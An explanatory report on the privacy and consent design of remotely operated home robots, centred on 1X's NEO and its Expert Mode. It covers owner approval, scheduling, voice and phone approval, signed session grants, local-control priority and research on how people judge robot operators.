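# Owner approval, scheduling and visible indicators for remotely operated home robots

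## Remote operation of home robots and the people it affects

Teleoperation is the control of a robot by a person elsewhere, who sees through its cameras and directs its movements. Makers of home robots use it because household work is hard to automate. Kitchens have different layouts, objects move from day to day, and a robot that can carry a cup on its own may fail to load a dishwasher. A remote operator can do the jobs the software cannot, and recordings of that work can then be used to train the software. Teleoperation also means that the household lets a stranger see inside the home through a machine that can walk, open doors and pick things up.

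The operator is the person who controls the robot remotely, usually an employee or contractor of its maker. A session is one continuous period in which an operator can see through the robot's cameras or move it. The owner is the person who bought or rents the robot and holds the account that controls it. A household member is anyone who lives in the home, with or without an account. A bystander is anyone else the robot may see or hear, such as a guest, carer, cleaner or neighbour at the door.

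Companies have not always been open about using remote operators. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech article on home robots, reports that Optimus robots poured drinks and chatted with guests at a Tesla event in October 2024 while remote operators did part of the work, and that Elon Musk did not mention the operators on stage. The robotics company 1X, by contrast, advertises the operator as a feature.

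### NEO and Expert Mode

1X opened pre-orders for its humanoid home robot, NEO, on 28 October 2025. NEO stands 5 feet 6 inches tall, weighs 66 pounds and has a soft body in a knitted suit. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month on subscription. 1X promised in its launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), that from the first day NEO would open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights at night. Owners can also give it a list of chores and a time to do them. In Expert Mode, the owner can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide the robot through a chore it can't do on its own. According to SMARTmania, the Expert is a 1X employee working in the United States who can connect only after the owner has booked the session and granted access. For now, 1X blocks cooking entirely, and its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, rules out very heavy, hot or sharp objects.

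1X states on its product page, *NEO*, that the robot "works autonomously by default". The best-known outside test suggests a much larger role for the operator, at least at launch. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* reports that NEO completed no tasks on its own when Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal spent a day with it at 1X's headquarters in October 2025. A person in a virtual-reality headset controlled everything it did. Even with a person in control, NEO nearly toppled over while closing the dishwasher and took two minutes to fold a shirt, according to the passage of Stern's article quoted in Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid 'Robot' Housekeeper* (2025). Bringing a bottle of water from the fridge took over a minute.

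The water bottle is revealing because 1X lists fetching things among the tasks NEO does alone from day one. But this was one day at the company's premises, with a robot that predates the production line, so it doesn't establish how much of a customer's housework an operator will do. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that Børnich told Stern NEO would do most things in the home autonomously once it shipped, with quality that would vary at first and improve as data came in.

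The company has since tried to reduce the need for operators. In January, 1X (2026) announced its World Model, software that generates a short video of how a requested task should look and then converts the video into movements. In 1X's own demonstrations, NEO uses the software to iron a shirt, water plants and scrub a plate. The robot still has trouble pouring, and according to SMARTmania, the software needs twelve seconds of computing for every five seconds of movement. If the software works as announced, remote sessions should become rarer, but how much rarer depends on how it performs in real homes.

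Published accounts conflict on whether any customer has a NEO at home, mostly because they date from different times. Segal (2025), in *1X*, a company profile from Contrary Research, writes that 1X "has started initial consumer deployments". The profile was last updated on 25 September 2025, a month before pre-orders opened, and the deployments it describes were of an earlier version, NEO Beta, to 1X's own sites and early test users.

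Production of the version on sale began later. 1X (2026) announced on 30 April 2026 that its factory in Hayward, California, had started full-scale production and that the robots were going to its research lab and to internal home testing. On the same day, in 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), Børnich told people on the waiting list that some would get their robot in 2026 and others later. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* gives the end of the year as the target for delivery to the first private customers. In November 2026, 1X was still asking for a $200 deposit on its product page, and SMARTmania still described the first American deliveries as upcoming.

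As of December 2026, 1X has promised first deliveries this year, but as far as is known, no one has publicly confirmed a delivery to a paying customer. The available evidence ends in November, so a delivery in the last weeks of the year remains possible.

1X says it sold out its first year's production of more than 10,000 robots in five days. But under its *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), a pre-order is a refundable deposit for a place on a waiting list, and the specifications on the website are a general illustration with no warranty. Buyers will see the terms of sale only when 1X invites them to complete the purchase. Until then, 1X can still change the privacy controls it has announced for Expert Mode.

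### The path of a session

NEO has two fisheye cameras in its head, roughly at an adult's eye level, each with 8.85 megapixels and 90 frames a second. The lenses have a very wide angle, so an operator who is folding laundry also sees much of the room. 1X promises to blur people in the picture, but SMARTmania points out that blurring a face leaves the rest of the home visible, including dishes in the sink and letters on the table. NEO also has four microphones, and blurring the picture does not protect the privacy of conversations.

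Two such cameras at full rate produce about 1.6 billion pixels a second. At 24 bits per pixel, that is about 38 gigabits a second, far more than a home connection can carry. The robot must compress or thin out the video before sending it out of the house, so the operator sees a reduced version of what the cameras capture. NEO has Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 5G. Because of the 5G connection, the robot may stay online even when the household router is turned off.

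In the demonstration for the Wall Street Journal, the remote operator wore a Quest 3, an ordinary consumer headset, and held two motion controllers. Road to VR attributes some of the robot's slowness to this equipment, because the operator works by sight alone, without feeling whether a surface is soft or hard, and probably with some delay. Slowness also reduces privacy, because the operator looks into the room for as long as the task takes. At two minutes a shirt, a basket of twenty takes forty minutes.

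The operator's hand movements travel back to the robot as commands. A handheld controller reports its position, orientation and a few button presses. One NEO arm and hand can move in 29 separate ways (7 in the arm and 22 in the hand), so software has to work out most of the finger and joint positions from far fewer inputs. Software therefore partly controls the robot even during a remote session, which will complicate any dispute over who is responsible for damage. Losing the connection can also be a physical hazard. SlashGear mentions a Tesla robot that collapsed on camera after its operator had apparently disconnected. A 66-pound robot carrying dishes needs a safe way to stop when the connection drops or the owner cuts it.

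1X uses recordings of remote sessions to improve the AI model that runs every NEO, so a recording from one home can remain useful to the company long after the session ends. The robot also occasionally sends some sensor data to 1X's servers while it works autonomously, with no operator connected. The company says it does not store this data there.

### Permission to see, to move and to keep

An owner who approves a session may be agreeing to let the operator see the home and move the robot in it, and to let the company keep the recording and train on it. An operator can watch a robot that is working by itself without ever touching the controls. 1X's product page is consistent with this, since one passage has the Expert "guide" NEO and another has the Expert "remotely supervise" it. An operator can hardly move a robot safely around a kitchen without seeing the kitchen, so permission to move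 the robot includes permission to see the home. Permission to keep the recording is separate from both, because a company could delete the stream after a session or store footage of chores that no operator ever watched.

A remote operator's view through the robot exposes the people in the home, and the robot's movements can break things or open drawers. A stored recording can also reach people who had no part in the session. Kathleen McGee, a technology lawyer and former official at the New York Attorney General's Office, told TechRadar that such data might get out through subpoenas, search warrants or intruders (*Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, 2025).

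1X treats training as a separate choice. It says in its published answers to customers that it does not sell the data or use them to build a profile of the user, and that owners can always opt out of helping to improve NEO. But Børnich told the Wall Street Journal that anyone who buys the robot in 2026 does so "because you're okay with that social contract", since the company cannot improve the product without customers' data. The two statements are only just compatible. The company expects early buyers to share their data, but lets each owner refuse.

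Timing matters more for permission to train on data than for the other two permissions, because viewing through the robot and moving it stop when a session ends. McGee says that once a company has trained a model on someone's data, the training is "virtually impossible to completely unwind". An owner who opts out after six months can stop further use and can perhaps have stored footage deleted, but the model will still retain what it learned from that footage.

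SMARTmania retells a case in which development versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 robot vacuum took pictures in testers' homes in 2020 to train image-recognition software. Gig workers in Venezuela labelled the objects in the pictures, and some shared images in closed groups on social media. One image showed a woman on the toilet. The testers had agreed to the data collection, and both iRobot and the labelling firm called the sharing a breach of contract.

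The people affected were testers, not ordinary customers, and nobody was operating the vacuum remotely, so the case is not evidence of how 1X's Experts behave. But consent and a contract did not keep the pictures from people who should not have had them. A light on the robot would not have helped either, because the harm happened later and elsewhere. Only limits on what the company collects, keeps and shares could have prevented it.

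### Different people, different interests

By buying the robot, the owner has accepted some intrusion in exchange for getting chores done, but the other people in the home have not agreed to this. 1X's pre-order terms define "you" as the individual placing the order, and that individual consents to the privacy policy. McGee notes that the data can nevertheless include video of everyone in the household, including children. A partner who works from home or a teenager with friends over is subject to much of the exposure but had no say in the purchase.

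The owner can also be a problem for these people, and controls that only the owner's account can use don't protect them from the owner. NEO's owner can pilot it from anywhere in the world with the mobile app and a headset, so the person watching through the robot may be a spouse or a parent instead of a 1X employee. Lance Ulanoff, who wrote the TechRadar article, once drove a remote-controlled robot around his home, and it "freaked out" his family.

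Bystanders know the least about remote operation. NEO is advertised as able to open the door to guests, so a visitor can be in front of its cameras before anyone has explained what they are. A cleaner or carer also may not be able to leave the room without giving up the job.

Some of the operators' interests conflict with the household's. Operators need a clear view to avoid breaking things, so blurring parts of the image or putting rooms off limits makes their work harder. They may also see things they would rather not have seen.

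Little is known about how the public weighs these concerns. TechRadar polled its WhatsApp followers about a home robot that a person can control remotely and that learns from data in the home. Of 870 answers, 409 were unsure but liked the idea of a housekeeping robot, 340 called it awful and a total breach of privacy, and 48 were happy to have it train in their home. The respondents were self-selected. The question also combined remote control with training, so the poll cannot show which of the two put people off.

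The controls on offer or under discussion each deal with a different part of the problem.

| Control | Problem it addresses | Permission it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Session approval: permission for one particular session | An operator connects without the owner's knowledge | See, move |
| Standing approval: permission given once for many later sessions | Consent fatigue, the decline in attention when people get the same request again and again | See, move |
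| Scheduling: sessions only at booked times | An operator appears at a bad moment | See, move |
| Indicator: a light, sound or movement that signals a connected operator or a recording camera | People nearby do not know that someone is watching | See, keep |
| No-go zone: an area on the robot's map that it must not enter | The robot walks into a bedroom or bathroom | Move, and to some extent see |
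| Video filter: software that blurs, masks or replaces parts of the picture before the operator sees it | Faces and private objects reach the operator | See |
| Household veto: the power of someone other than the owner to prevent or stop a session | The owner agrees on everyone's behalf | See, move |
| Training opt-out | The company trains on footage from the home | Keep |
| Session log: a record of who connected, when, for what task and what the robot did | Misuse goes unnoticed, or nobody can prove it | None directly; it allows checks afterwards |

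## How an owner grants and ends a remote session

A working session approval has five steps, even though the owner may only have to tap once on a phone. A fault in any step can give an operator access on terms the owner never accepted.

1. Someone asks for a session. This may be the owner, the company, or the robot's software after a chore has failed. No operator can see anything yet.
2. The system works out who is answering the request, for instance from the lock on a phone or the sound of a voice.
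3. That person accepts or refuses. If they accept, the system stores a grant, which is a record of what the operator may do and until when.
4. The operator connects. The robot or the company's server compares the connection with the grant, then opens the video and the controls.
5. The session ends because time has run out, the job is done or someone has withdrawn permission. The operator cannot come back without a new grant.

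An owner who approves a session days in advance can't know that, for example, a sick child will be asleep on the sofa when it starts. A short second confirmation just before the video opens lets the owner refuse if circumstances have changed. It also prevents the operator from connecting if everyone has forgotten the booking.

Sessions also need a rule for interruptions. If the Wi-Fi fails for ten seconds, most owners would want the operator to resume. If it fails for an hour, the household will assume the operator has gone, and a silent return would be an intrusion. A fixed limit, such as one minute, would separate the two cases. A shift change raises a similar problem, because a household that approved one operator may suddenly have another looking around its kitchen.

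### What a grant has to specify

A complete grant names the task, the operator, the rooms and the latest time the session can end. It also states whether the operator may move the robot or only watch, and whether the company may keep the recording. A grant that records only "yes" leaves almost all of this to the operator.

Software can enforce some of these terms much better than others. It can end a session on time with only a clock, keep the robot to certain rooms if it has a good map, and use a login to tie the session to one employee. Holding the operator to the agreed task is far harder. An operator emptying a dishwasher has to open cupboards, and software can't easily distinguish the cupboard for plates from the one where the family keeps its medicines. In practice, the agreed task serves mainly as an instruction to the operator and as a standard for judging the session if the owner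 complains later. The owner can't check whether the company follows the terms on keeping the recording, because the recording is on the company's own servers.

The session should end when the task is finished or the time is up, whichever comes first. Without a time limit, a session to "tidy the living room" would last as long as the operator kept finding things to tidy. But a strict limit can run out while the robot is holding a full glass or something much heavier, since 1X says NEO can carry 55 pounds. The operator therefore needs a warning a few minutes before the end and perhaps an extra half minute to put things down.

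An owner who withdraws approval may have seen something alarming, so the video and remote controls should stop at once. The robot's own software then has to bring it to a safe stand with whatever it is carrying. It would make sense to give owners two commands, one that lets the operator set the object down and disconnect, and one that cuts the video and controls immediately. After either command, the operator still remembers the room, and any recording made up to that point still exists unless the company deletes it.

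### The procedure announced for NEO

The feature descriptions on 1X's product page mostly cover booking. Press reports describe the other steps but don't quite agree with each other.

SMARTmania gives the fullest account, in which the owner books a time and later lets the Expert in with a spoken command or on the phone. AiNews' *1X’s NEO Home Robot Launches* likewise reports that owners must actively consent each time an Expert connects and can end a session whenever they like. This is weak confirmation, because the article's writer credits ChatGPT with help in drafting it and both outlets presumably rely on 1X's statements.

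Other reports mention no second approval to let the operator in. According to Fortune (2025), customers book a session in an app and list the chores they want done, and an operator then carries them out. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* describes remote operation as happening only on request, in sessions the owner has scheduled.

The discrepancy matters if an owner forgets a booking. Unless NEO needs a second approval at the booked time, a stranger will start operating the robot when the owner isn't expecting it, and may see them at a private moment. SMARTmania's version seems more likely because it is later and more detailed, but no one outside 1X appears to have published a test confirming it on a customer's robot.

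Reports give even less detail about how a session ends. BGR writes that owners use the app to schedule tasks, "which they can terminate at any time". That could mean cutting off a live operator or only cancelling a task. None of these reports explains what NEO does in the seconds after the owner ends a session, or whether a spoken "stop" is enough to end one.

The owner also has some control over the task. Road to VR mentions a configurable list of harder chores for the operators. *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Promises Help With Household Chores* (Jungco, 2025) quotes the Wall Street Journal as saying that the safeguards include "controls over when and what the operator can do". If the list is the only control over "what", it shows the operator which chores the owner wants done but doesn't prevent other actions, such as opening a desk when the listed chore is dishes.

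The training opt-out is separate from the approval of any session. An operator cannot see or move anything until the owner approves the session, but the company can use the data for improvement until the owner opts out. An owner who approves a session and has never opened the settings has presumably agreed to both the session and this use of the data. Jungco adds that owners can use the app to review what they share, but doesn't report whether they can do so before a session starts.

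1X may also seek an agreement at the time of purchase. The Jerusalem Post, relaying Børnich's interview with the Wall Street Journal, reports that 1X will ask anyone who pre-orders the robot to agree that operators can look into their home. This agreement can't replace session approval because it doesn't specify a day, task or person. Buyers would also give it without knowing how often they will need an operator, since 1X has not specified which functions will work without human help at launch, as OODAloop notes. BGR suggests that any task longer than about 30 seconds is probably too much for NEO alone. If that is right, remote sessions will be a routine part of owning one.

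Set against a complete grant, the announced procedure has these gaps:

| Term of the grant | Announced for NEO | Not settled by the published accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The owner lists chores in the app | Whether the robot blocks anything outside the list |
| Duration | The owner books a time and can end the session | Whether the session also ends by itself, and when |
| Rooms | The owner marks no-go zones | Whether the owner can limit one session to one room |
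| Operator | A 1X employee in the United States | Whether the owner learns who it is or can turn a person down |
| See and move | The owner lets the operator in | Whether the owner can allow watching without movement |
| Keep | The owner can opt out of data use | Whether the owner can exclude a single session |

### A yes from a child, a guest or a television

If the owner can let an Expert in by voice, it matters whose voice the robot accepts. 1X's order page advertises that speaking to NEO gives access to "all features without using devices". Oitzman (2025), in *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder*, reports 1X's claim that the robot can recognise when someone is addressing it, and so responds only when appropriate.

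That should help with a television, since an actor who says "yes, come in" is not talking to the robot. NEO's four beamforming microphones could also help. Beamforming identifies a sound's direction from tiny differences in when it reaches each microphone, so software could learn to ignore sound from the television's corner. Whether 1X uses the microphones this way when someone approves a session is unknown.

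A yes from a child or a guest is harder to reject, because they really are talking to the robot. The software would have to identify the speaker, and the product page's list of features does not mention recognition of the owner's voice. Such recognition would compare the speaker's voice with a stored sample. It would sometimes accept a sister who sounds similar and sometimes reject an owner who has a cold. A stricter setting would make the first error less frequent and the second more frequent. A good recording of the owner might also be accepted.

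Approving a session by phone is safer than approving it by voice, provided the app requires a fingerprint, face scan or code every time. If an unlocked phone is enough, a child who has borrowed it to play a game can approve a session as easily as by voice.

A wrong yes can do less harm if voice commands work only within sessions the owner has already booked in the app. A ten-year-old who says yes might then start a session at a bad moment, but it would still be at the time and for the chore the owner booked. If a voice command can both book and open a session, the child can use one sentence to bring in an operator the owner did not expect. The promise of "all features" by voice suggests the second design, though advertising copy is poor evidence for the details of access control.

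Ending a session needs less protection than starting one, because a mistaken "start" shows a stranger the home, while a mistaken "stop" only leaves a chore unfinished, such as loading the dishwasher. The robot can therefore reasonably obey "stop" from any voice and accept "start" only from an identified owner, regardless of whether other household members can refuse a session beforehand.

### Sessions that the owner did not ask for

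Under NEO's announced procedure, the owner first asks for help. This has a security benefit, because an owner who has just asked for help expects a request to confirm it and has good reason to distrust one that arrives unprompted.

The robot may also need help halfway through a chore. TechRadar describes 1X technicians taking over, with the owner's permission, when NEO meets an unfamiliar situation, which suggests that some requests could come from the robot or the company. The owner would then be deciding under some pressure, perhaps in a meeting, with the chore half done. Regular requests would also get owners used to approving sessions they didn't initiate, and someone could exploit that habit by sending a fake request. The request should at least name the chore that failed and show where the robot is. If the owner refuses, the robot should park safely, and the only consequence should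 be the unfinished chore.

Standing approval avoids interrupting the owner for every session. A robot folding laundry at a table might get stuck on a sleeve several times an evening and need ten seconds of help each time. Asking the owner would take longer than the help itself, and constant prompts would wear on the owner's attention. But a permission that covers hundreds of future sessions should be narrower than a permission for one. A standing approval to "help when needed" would come close to letting the company decide when to enter the home. The owner could instead allow a view of the folding table only, for this one chore, for at most a minute at a time, with the approval expiring after a month unless renewed. The app should list each connection afterwards, because the owner won't have seen a request for it.

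An emergency is the strongest case for letting an operator connect without asking. A person who has fallen and lost consciousness can't tap a button, and an operator who can look around the room may see whether to call an ambulance. The household must therefore agree in advance, and the agreement should come from the person who might need help, who is often not the owner. For example, if an adult daughter bought the robot for her father, he should be the one to agree.

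An emergency exception to owner approval needs a reliable trigger. A pressed alarm button is clear evidence that someone wants help. Software that looks for people on the floor will sometimes mistake someone doing yoga for someone who has fallen, and a false alarm shows a stranger a scene the household never meant to share. The robot can reduce such errors by speaking first and connecting only if it gets no answer within a set time. The operator could start with permission to see and speak, and move the robot only if that would help. The household should receive a notice afterwards with the time and the reason. Who may declare an emergency also matters, because if the company's staff can do so on their own judgement, they can bypass every other approval.

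### Two people steering one robot

More than one person may be able to control the same robot. NEO's owner can pilot it with the app and a headset, and an Expert can guide it during a session. If both send commands, an arm might start towards a shelf and then swing back towards someone standing beside the robot.

A rule that gives local control priority prevents this. Local control means control by someone next to the robot, for example through a button on its body. As soon as that person takes over, the robot ignores movement commands from anywhere else, and only an action at the robot can hand control back. Local control has priority because the robot can hit the person beside it, and the remote operator has a limited view and probably some delay. The rule also applies to owners when they are remote, so an owner steering from an airport should have no priority over a babysitter in the room.

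In a factory, such a rule would mainly protect people from movement. It would only partly solve the problem in a home, because an operator who can no longer control the robot may still see its video. When someone takes local control, a home robot should also cut off the operator's video and require a new approval to restore it. 1X lists 95 per cent "backdrivability" for NEO's tendon drive, which means that the joints give way when someone pushes them. This makes contact safer, but pushing the arm away does not stop the operator from seeing through the cameras.

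### Whether the robot or the server checks the grant

A Reddit user quoted by TechRadar feared that police with a warrant could make an operator search a home through NEO while the owner was out shopping. The user added that this would be illegal but technically possible. TechRadar's Lance Ulanoff considers such a search extremely unlikely. Whether it is technically possible depends on which machine checks whether the owner has granted the session.

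If only the company's server checks the owner's grant, the robot opens the video when the server tells it to and carries out any other instruction the server sends. Anyone who controls the server can then start a session without a grant. That could be an intruder, an employee with high-level access, or the company itself under legal pressure. A single flaw in the server could expose every robot connected to it.

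The robot can instead check the grant itself, using a digital signature. During set-up, the owner's phone creates two mathematically linked numbers, called keys. It keeps the private key and gives the public key to the robot. When the owner approves a session, the phone signs the exact terms with the private key. The server passes the signed grant to the robot, which uses the public key to verify that this phone signed these terms. If anyone changes the end time from 2:40 to 4:40 on the way, the verification fails. Each grant also carries a number that the robot accepts only once, so nobody can reuse an old grant. The robot times the session on its own clock and shuts off the video itself at the end time.

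This design can include voice approval. The owner signs the booking on the phone, and the robot recognizes the spoken "yes" itself instead of relying on the server. Processing speech on the robot helps even more when the owner wants to end a session. In a server-based system, a tap on "end session" has to travel from the phone to the server and then to the robot, and a phone with no reception can't send it. A robot that processes "stop" itself can cut the video immediately. Switching off the router is a poor fallback for NEO because the robot also has a 5G connection.

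Even if the robot itself checks for the owner's approval, the owner must still trust the manufacturer, which writes the robot's software and could remove the check in an update. Replacing a lost phone creates another risk. If customer support can register a new phone for the owner, a caller who deceives customer support can get their own phone registered. Requiring someone to press a button on the robot before it accepts a new phone would stop most such attempts from outside the home.

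1X's public statements fit either design. AiNews reports the company's assurance that Experts cannot access NEO without permission, and Jungco reports that 1X encrypts customer data and restricts access to it. Encryption protects the video from outsiders in transit, but it isn't evidence that the robot would refuse an instruction from 1X's own server.

A reviewer with a delivered robot could test some of this in an afternoon. They could let a booked time pass without admitting anyone, ask a guest to approve a session, or interrupt the connection for five minutes and see whether the operator returns unannounced. They could also switch off the phone during a session and say "stop". Testing the server would require 1X's cooperation, because someone with full access to it would have to check that they can't open a robot's video without a grant.

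### What the approver should know about the operator

Even a perfectly enforced grant of access is of little use if the owner misunderstands whom they are letting in. In *Framing Effects on Privacy Concerns about a Home Telepresence Robot*, Rueben, Bernieri and colleagues (2017) tested how much the description of an operator changes people's reactions. A telepresence robot lets a distant person see and move around a place. In four online studies, participants read a short introduction to the operator, watched an animation of a two-armed robot in a home, and answered questions. The robot did the same things regardless of which operator was described.

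In the first study, the robot opened a refrigerator, looked inside and closed it. Thirty-one people read that their sister was operating it, and 33 read that the operator was a home appraiser they had once spoken to on the phone. The sister group was more comfortable by 0.85 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, about four in five people in that group were more comfortable than the average person in the appraiser group. The appraiser group felt a stronger need to be at home during the session, by 0.79 standard deviations, and many of them called the appraiser "nosy".

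The effect reappeared when 41 people in the second study saw both versions. In the third study, with 61 people, the robot made a chess move, and its operator was either a regular chess partner or a stranger from a chess website. Ratings of the operator's presence differed by about 1.5 points on a nine-point scale. The stranger's robot also scored worse on a measure that included how much people wanted it to drive and move its arms more slowly, although the robot moved at the same speed in both cases.

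The fourth study comes closest to the situation in an owner's home. Its 65 participants imagined a party guest who could attend only through the robot, first as a close friend or someone they had met that day, and then as the other. In four short videos, the robot looked at them, opened a desk drawer, picked up a family photograph and entered a messy bedroom. Participants were more concerned about the stranger on all four privacy measures. Who operated the robot accounted for 44 to 65 per cent of the variation in answers that other factors in the statistical model did not explain. These percentages are so high partly because each person judged both operators, which removes constant differences between participants.

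The participants were paid online workers watching animations. They did not have a robot at home, and nobody asked them to approve a session. The appraiser differed from the sister in occupation and purpose as well as familiarity, and none of the strangers worked for the robot's maker. So the studies can't predict how many NEO owners would turn an Expert away, but they are good evidence that people judge the same behaviour very differently depending on who they think is operating the robot.

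An approval screen should give priority to facts about access over details that create familiarity. Rueben and colleagues recommend that designers consider how a robot's appearance, speech and advertising encourage particular interpretations. A company could follow that advice by showing the operator's first name and a smiling photograph, making a stranger feel more like a friend without changing what the stranger can see. The term "1X Expert" already has some of this effect, because it emphasizes skill and omits that the owner has never met the person.

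Assurances that operators are trustworthy would also fail to address much of the concern. In the fourth study, trust in the operator explained at most a quarter of the variation in any privacy measure, and only about 7.5 per cent of the variation in worries about the operator handling belongings or seeing a mess. When the participants ranked the videos, 45 of the 65 chose the opened desk drawer as the most concerning, compared with 14 for the bedroom and 2 for the robot's gaze. The screen should therefore include drawers and cupboards, especially since software is so bad at keeping an operator out of the wrong one.

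A notice for a dishwasher session might read: "A 1X employee in the United States, whom you have not met, will see and hear your kitchen from 2:00 until 2:40 at the latest. They will move the robot and open the cupboards above the sink. 1X will keep the recording and train on it unless you switch this off here. Say 'stop' to cut the connection." 1X has not yet published some of the details this example includes, such as whether sessions have a fixed end time and whether owners can make a choice about the recording for each session. The notice is also longer than the usual phone request, and few owners will read it carefully after seeing it many times.

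## Scheduled sessions and empty homes

An owner who books a session decides the time and the chores before any operator connects. Booking also gives everyone who knows about it time to put away letters and medicines, close a bedroom door or arrange to be out. If the booking appears only in the owner's app, a lodger or a visiting grandmother finds out only when the robot starts to move. A message to everyone in the home the evening before would prevent most of these surprises.

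Reports on NEO describe two kinds of booking. Fortune reports that customers schedule cleaning sessions, which sounds like making an appointment. 1X has also promised an app in which owners set time windows when operators may take control. A household with an appointment from 2:00 to 2:40 on Thursday knows when to expect a stranger. If the window is nine to five on weekdays, the household doesn't know when in those forty hours an operator will connect, even if the operator is connected for only one of them. Repeat bookings also weaken the owner's control, because a single tap to repeat a session weekly gives standing approval for 52 sessions a year.

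Factories have used scheduled remote access for some time. The networking company Cisco sells a system for remote access to industrial equipment that lets an administrator allow users to connect at any time, allow them to connect during a set period, or require approval each time. Users with scheduled access don't have to ask again when the period begins. The procedure that SMARTmania describes for NEO is stricter because it requires both a booked time and a fresh approval.

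Cisco's *Scheduled access to a remote asset* also notes that changing a schedule does not affect sessions already under way. That makes sense in a factory, where a schedule change could otherwise cut off a technician halfway through a repair. In a home, it would mislead an owner who is heading back early and moves the end of a session from 2:40 to 2:15, expecting the operator to be gone by then. A home system should either apply the change at once or warn the owner that the operator is still connected.

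### Booked on Monday, ill on Thursday

Suppose that on Monday a mother books a robot laundry session for Thursday at 14:00, when she and her husband will be at work and their daughter at school. On Thursday morning the girl has a fever. Her father stays home with her, she falls asleep on the living-room sofa, and nobody remembers the robot session.

If Monday's approval is enough, the operator connects at 14:00 and walks NEO into the living room to fetch the laundry basket. The operator sees a sleeping child in her pyjamas and a father who didn't know anyone was coming. The company has kept to every term of the booking. The mother agreed to the session because she expected the house to be empty, but that condition wasn't in the booking.

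If a second approval were required at the start of the session, she would get a prompt on her phone at 13:55. If she thought of the fever, she would refuse, and the operator would not see the child. But she is in a meeting ten miles away, and a prompt that reads "Laundry, 14:00, approve?" gives her no reason to think of it. Her approval would confirm that she still wants the laundry done, but not that the house is empty, because she can't see inside.

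The prompt could remind her of the condition: "You booked this session for an empty home. Is it still empty?" The robot could also look around before any operator connects and add that someone seems to be on the sofa. If it analyses the picture on board, it can warn the mother without any outsider seeing the child. If she doesn't answer, the session should not start, because she may not have seen the question and hasn't agreed.

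If the robot itself has to hear a spoken approval, at least one person in the home knows about the session. Approval by phone is more convenient because it works from anywhere, but it reveals less about who is at home. An owner who wants the laundry finished before she gets home has to approve by phone.

A late-cancellation fee would make things worse. Many businesses charge for missed appointments, and a company that pays operators by the hour would have a good reason to do the same. But if a family had to pay $20 to protect a sick child's privacy by refusing a session at 13:55, they would have a reason to let the session go ahead.

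### The cost of waiting for an answer

Companies have a financial reason to prefer approval in advance. The following figures are illustrative, not from 1X or any other company. A job takes an operator 30 minutes, and the owner has to approve it on the spot. The owner approves 80 per cent of requests, after 5 minutes on average. For the other 20 per cent, nobody answers within 10 minutes and the operator gives up.

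When the owner approves, the job occupies the operator for 35 minutes, of which 30 are work. When nobody answers, it occupies the operator for 10 minutes with no work at all. The averages per request are:

- Work: 0.8 × 30 = 24 minutes
- Time occupied: (0.8 × 35) + (0.2 × 10) = 30 minutes
- Share of time spent working: 24 ÷ 30 = 80 per cent

The company therefore pays for 37.5 minutes of an operator's time for each completed 30-minute job. If owners had approved in advance, the operator could start immediately and the company would pay for 30 minutes.

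The loss is greater for short jobs. With the same waiting times, an operator works 8 of every 14 minutes (57 per cent) on 10-minute jobs and 48 of every 54 minutes (89 per cent) on one-hour jobs. On-the-spot approval thus gives the company a reason to prefer long sessions, even though they expose more of the home.

Most of this loss is avoidable. Of the 6 minutes lost per request, the operator spends 4 waiting for owners who do say yes. The company could send the request 15 minutes before the slot, while the operator is still busy in another home. Operators would then not have to wait for owners who answer within 10 minutes, and the company could offer unclaimed slots to other households. A child is also much less likely to fall ill in the last 15 minutes than in the three days since the booking. The cost of idle operators is therefore a good reason to ask slightly early, but not to ask only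 on Monday.

Bookings also let a company spread its work over the day. If each of 10,000 robots, roughly 1X's first year of production, needed one half-hour session a day, operators would have to work 5,000 hours a day. The company would need 500 operators at a time if the sessions were spread evenly over ten hours, but 2,500 if all the owners wanted them in the same two hours of the evening. Differences in time zone would lower the peak somewhat, but the company would still want bookings in the middle of the working day, when many homes are empty.

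Owners may find booking tiresome. The NESS (2025), a sceptics' site, doubts that anyone will schedule a time for someone else to empty a dishwasher of clean plates. This objection concerns NEO's usefulness, but it also matters for consent. If booking a five-minute job takes more effort than the job, owners can give up on the feature, save up chores for one long session, or set a weekly repeat and forget about it. Long sessions and forgotten repeats both leave the household with less control than the booking system seems to offer.

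1X says NEO runs for four hours on a charge and that six minutes of charging adds another hour. An operator could work most of a day with short charging breaks, so any limit on session length has to be set in the booking.

### Chores while everyone is out

1X promises owners who schedule chores for NEO that they will "come back to a cleaner home everyday". Jang and colleagues make nearly the same promise in the launch announcement and add that NEO can work while the owner relaxes or works nearby, so 1X advertises NEO for occupied homes as well as empty ones. The promise covers chores the robot does by itself, not Expert sessions.

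In practice the two will be hard to separate, because robots still fail at chores they are supposed to be able to do. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports results that Figure, another maker of humanoid robots, published in September 2026. Figure tested its robots on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes where they had not trained. They finished the whole task in 56 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for a version not trained on the company's recordings of human behaviour.

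These are Figure's numbers for its own robot, and NEO may do better or worse, but they give a rough idea of how often a robot working alone would let its owner "come back to a cleaner home". If a robot has a 56 per cent chance of finishing each chore and its failures are independent, it will finish a list of three chores on about 18 per cent of days. On the other days, the owner will come back to at least one unfinished chore, unless an operator has stepped in. A company that wants to keep its promise therefore has an incentive to get permission for remote help while nobody is home.

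Road to VR considers NEO's slowness a minor problem because owners can schedule tasks for when they are away. That is probably right about convenience, but it creates a privacy problem. The slowest tasks, which give the remote operator the longest view of the home, are done when no one is there to notice.

One advantage of an empty home is that the operator has nobody to watch or overhear. A family mainly worried about being watched might sensibly book every session for when they are out.

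A family that schedules sessions for when nobody is home gives up the ability to step in. Nobody is there to see the coloured light that signals a connected operator, say "stop", or take over by pressing a button on the robot. Drawers are also just as private when the house is empty, and they worried most of Rueben and colleagues' participants more than the robot's gaze did.

Misuse can be much less dramatic than the police search that the Reddit user in TechRadar's article feared. An operator putting away socks has to open a drawer, and may be able to read a letter inside. Someone in the room might notice the robot bending over the drawer for longer than the task requires.

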